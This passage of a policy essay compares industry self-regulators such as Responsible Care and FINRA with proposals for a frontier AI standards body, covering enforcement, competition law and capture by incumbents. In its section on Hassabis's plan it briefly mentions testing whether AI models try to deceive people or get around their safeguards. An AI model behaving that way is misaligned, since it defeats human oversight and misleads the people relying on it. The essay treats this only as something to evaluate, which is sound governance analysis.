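Responsible Care may have done more for safety than for pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, studied almost 3,000 chemical plants between 1988 and 2005 and estimated that the program reduced the likelihood of accidents by about 69%. This effect is surprisingly large for a program with such weak sanctions. Companies may have followed the parts of the codes that were in their own interest and neglected the rest, since an accident can destroy a company's own plant and kill its workers, whereas most of the harm from pollution falls on other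 people.

From 2005, the association required members to have outside auditors certify that they had a suitable system for managing health, safety and environmental risks, so a company could no longer keep its membership just by saying that it followed the program. This made joining harder for a company that had no intention of changing, but it didn't set a limit on emissions or accidents. A company that reviews its emissions every year but never reduces them can still pass an audit that checks whether it has a review procedure.

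### Why a broker can't ignore FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates American stockbrokers. As SiliconANGLE explains, it is a nonprofit supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and funded by the firms it regulates. It can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and it can bar individuals from the industry.

Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to a registered association, and FINRA is the only one. A brokerage that FINRA expels therefore generally has to close, whereas a chemical company that left its trade association could go on making chemicals.

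Suppose following a rule costs a brokerage 4, and FINRA expels one in ten of the firms that break it. If membership were voluntary and worth 10, the expected penalty would be 1, so the firm would break the rule. Because the law requires membership, expulsion closes the firm and costs it 100. The expected penalty is then 10, so the firm complies, even though inspectors are no more likely to catch it.

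FINRA's fines also depend on this threat. In 2011 a federal appeals court ruled in *Fiero v. FINRA* that FINRA couldn't sue to collect its fines. A firm that wants to stay in business has to pay anyway, but someone who has already left the industry can ignore the fine.

Even with these powers, discipline can be slow. FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, didn't expel Stratton Oakmont until December 1996, after years of complaints about the brokerage. Courts have also limited how quickly FINRA can act. It tried to expel Alpine Securities through a fast-track procedure, but in November 2024 another appeals court temporarily barred it from expelling the firm before the SEC had reviewed the case. The judges thought it was probably unconstitutional for a private body to put a firm out of business without giving the government a chance to intervene.

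### The plan for a similar body for AI

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an AI standards body modeled on FINRA. At first, companies with the most capable models would voluntarily share them with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would test whether the models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether they tried to deceive people or get around their safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before a company could offer it in the United States. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown.

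Anthropic's Dario Amodei favored a stricter approach, with a federal agency that could block a release from its first day, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). Hassabis hoped starting with volunteers would be faster. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he said the body should ideally be running before the end of the year and that the Trump administration's reaction had been very positive.

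*Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 14 that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had been in talks about such a body, but that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly advised President Trump against the idea. The talks began before Amodei's September 12 essay publicly calling for a slower pace, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, so they weren't a response to the essay. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with the other two (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

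By September 24 the three companies had decided to go ahead without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan (2026) explains in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that a draft executive order that would have given it federal backing had failed to win enough support within the administration. The body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, but nobody had said how it would enforce these standards.

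李's Chinese-language summary of the same reporting, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, says that the working group was still debating whether the body should test models itself or leave that to the Commerce Department's testing center. The group also hadn't settled who could join. It was considering former officials from both parties to lead the body, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, but hadn't yet approached everyone on its list.

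The authority isn't known to have started work by early December. The White House has meanwhile announced deadlines for the six companies that signed its voluntary accord on AI safety on September 29. They are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 and have January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The six include Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders had opposed the federal version of the standards body.

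Auditors could supply the evidence that any system of discipline needs. But Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology argued in Rubio-Licht (2026), *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that auditors can't change a company's behavior on their own, and that companies would also have to be required to fix the problems auditors found. At Peach Bottom, for example, INPO's inspectors had found the plant's problems long before anyone forced the company to deal with them.

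### Who could be expelled, and from what

| Body | What a firm risks by breaking the rules | Government power behind it |
|---|---|---|
| INPO | Embarrassment, higher premiums, loss of insurance | The NRC can shut a reactor |
| Responsible Care | Membership of a trade association | None specific to the program |
| FINRA | Fines, suspension, the right to do business | The law requires membership |
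| Hassabis's plan, first stage | Some prestige | Federal oversight, but no required test |
| Hassabis's plan, later stage | Access to the US market for a model | A required test |
| The three companies' plan | Not yet decided | None so far |

In the first stage of Hassabis's plan, a company that refused to share its model would lose very little. Hassabis expects the title of "Frontier Lab" to carry prestige, but a company would earn it by building a model that scored well enough on tests of ability. A careless company with a powerful model would therefore qualify as easily as a careful one. The body could discipline companies that broke the rules by taking the title away from them.

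The later stage would have much more force, because the United States is too large a market for most AI companies to give up. The penalty would also be easier to use, because it would fall on one model rather than the whole company. A regulator might hesitate to close OpenAI over one failed test, but it could delay one OpenAI model for a month. This only works if the test comes before release. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, keeping it off the market won't retrieve the copies.

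A more basic problem with the three companies' own plan is that the likeliest defectors may never join. According to the same Chinese summary, Meta and many developers of open models weren't expected to be in the first round of evaluations, though the standards might apply to them later. A company that never joined can't be threatened with expulsion. The threat would work best against Google, OpenAI and Anthropic themselves, which would have trouble explaining to customers why the body they founded had expelled them.

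The body would become more powerful if other organizations relied on its decisions. Suppose following its standards costs a developer 5 and membership brings it 2 in goodwill, so the developer stays out. If insurers then charged non-members 2 more, and government agencies gave members another 3 in value by buying only from them, membership would be worth 7 and the developer would join. INPO's insurer played a similar role, although it could do so partly because the utilities owned it.

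### What competition law allows

If the body has no legal powers, its members might try to punish a defector by refusing to do business with it. This is legally risky in the United States, where the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. A joint refusal to deal with a rival can be such an agreement.

A good motive isn't enough to make a boycott legal. In the 1930s, a guild of American dress designers agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Supreme Court ruled against the guild in *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), holding that the boycott would have been illegal even if the copying was also illegal. The designers couldn't set up their own system for punishing copying, though they could have asked a court or Congress to stop it.

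Safety arguments have also failed in court. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competing on price, saying that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because companies can't justify an agreement not to compete by claiming that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down would have to show why their agreement was different.

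The law restricts companies much less when they act alone. Google would usually be free to decide by itself to stop renting computing power to a careless developer. But if Google, Microsoft and Amazon agreed to cut the developer off, the developer could sue them and the government could investigate. Yet only the joint punishment would do the developer much harm, because it could easily replace one supplier.

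Companies can still report a defector to the authorities, lobby together for a law, and agree on common safety tests that each may choose to use. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller describes several existing routes for joint safety work and argues that companies have more room for it than the debate about a special exemption suggests. OpenAI's Sam Altman seemed to agree. ABC News reported that he said publicly in September that the company didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

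Others suspect that companies want the exemption for different reasons. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. A European case shows why such suspicion can be reasonable. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The carmakers had reached the agreement in technical meetings that also involved some legitimate cooperation.

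In July, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a narrower exemption that would cover AI companies that share information about threats (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). Sharing information could help them discover a defector's breach sooner, but it is very different from jointly punishing a rival. FINRA can expel firms without breaking competition law because Congress gave it that role and the SEC supervises it. An AI body with the power to shut companies out of the market would probably need a similar mandate and supervision.

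### Whether incumbents would write the rules for themselves

The companies best able to design safety tests also have the most to gain from making those tests hard for newcomers. Suppose each new model needs $20 million of testing. That is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $40 million. The large companies might sincerely believe the tests are necessary and still benefit from them.

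Established firms have captured a safety standard before. In 1980 an American fire safety association was due to vote on whether its electrical code should allow plastic pipes for wiring. Steel pipe makers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change, which lost by 394 votes to 390. A plastic pipe maker sued, and in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court let stand a verdict against the largest of the steel pipe makers. Competition law therefore offers some protection against biased standards, but in this case it took eight years.

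Hassabis's plan tries to prevent this. The body it proposes would have independent experts and representatives of open-source developers on its board, and it would exempt models below the frontier, including those from most startups and universities. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can usually afford to have it tested. The body would eventually write tests without the companies' help, making it harder for companies to choose questions their own models could answer.

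FINRA has further safeguards that an AI body could copy. Its board must have more public members than industry members, and the law forbids it from making rules that restrict competition unnecessarily. The SEC also has to approve most of its rules, so a small brokerage that objects to a proposed rule can complain to an agency that doesn't compete with it.

This is a good reply to the objection as long as the government makes the final decision, as it would under Hassabis's plan. It is much weaker for the version the three companies were planning in September, which had no federal overseer. They could still give independent members a majority on the board and let outsiders appeal its decisions. But if the companies kept control of the budget and could leave whenever they liked, the board might hesitate to punish one of them, and a rival it did punish would have good reason to call the decision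 unfair.
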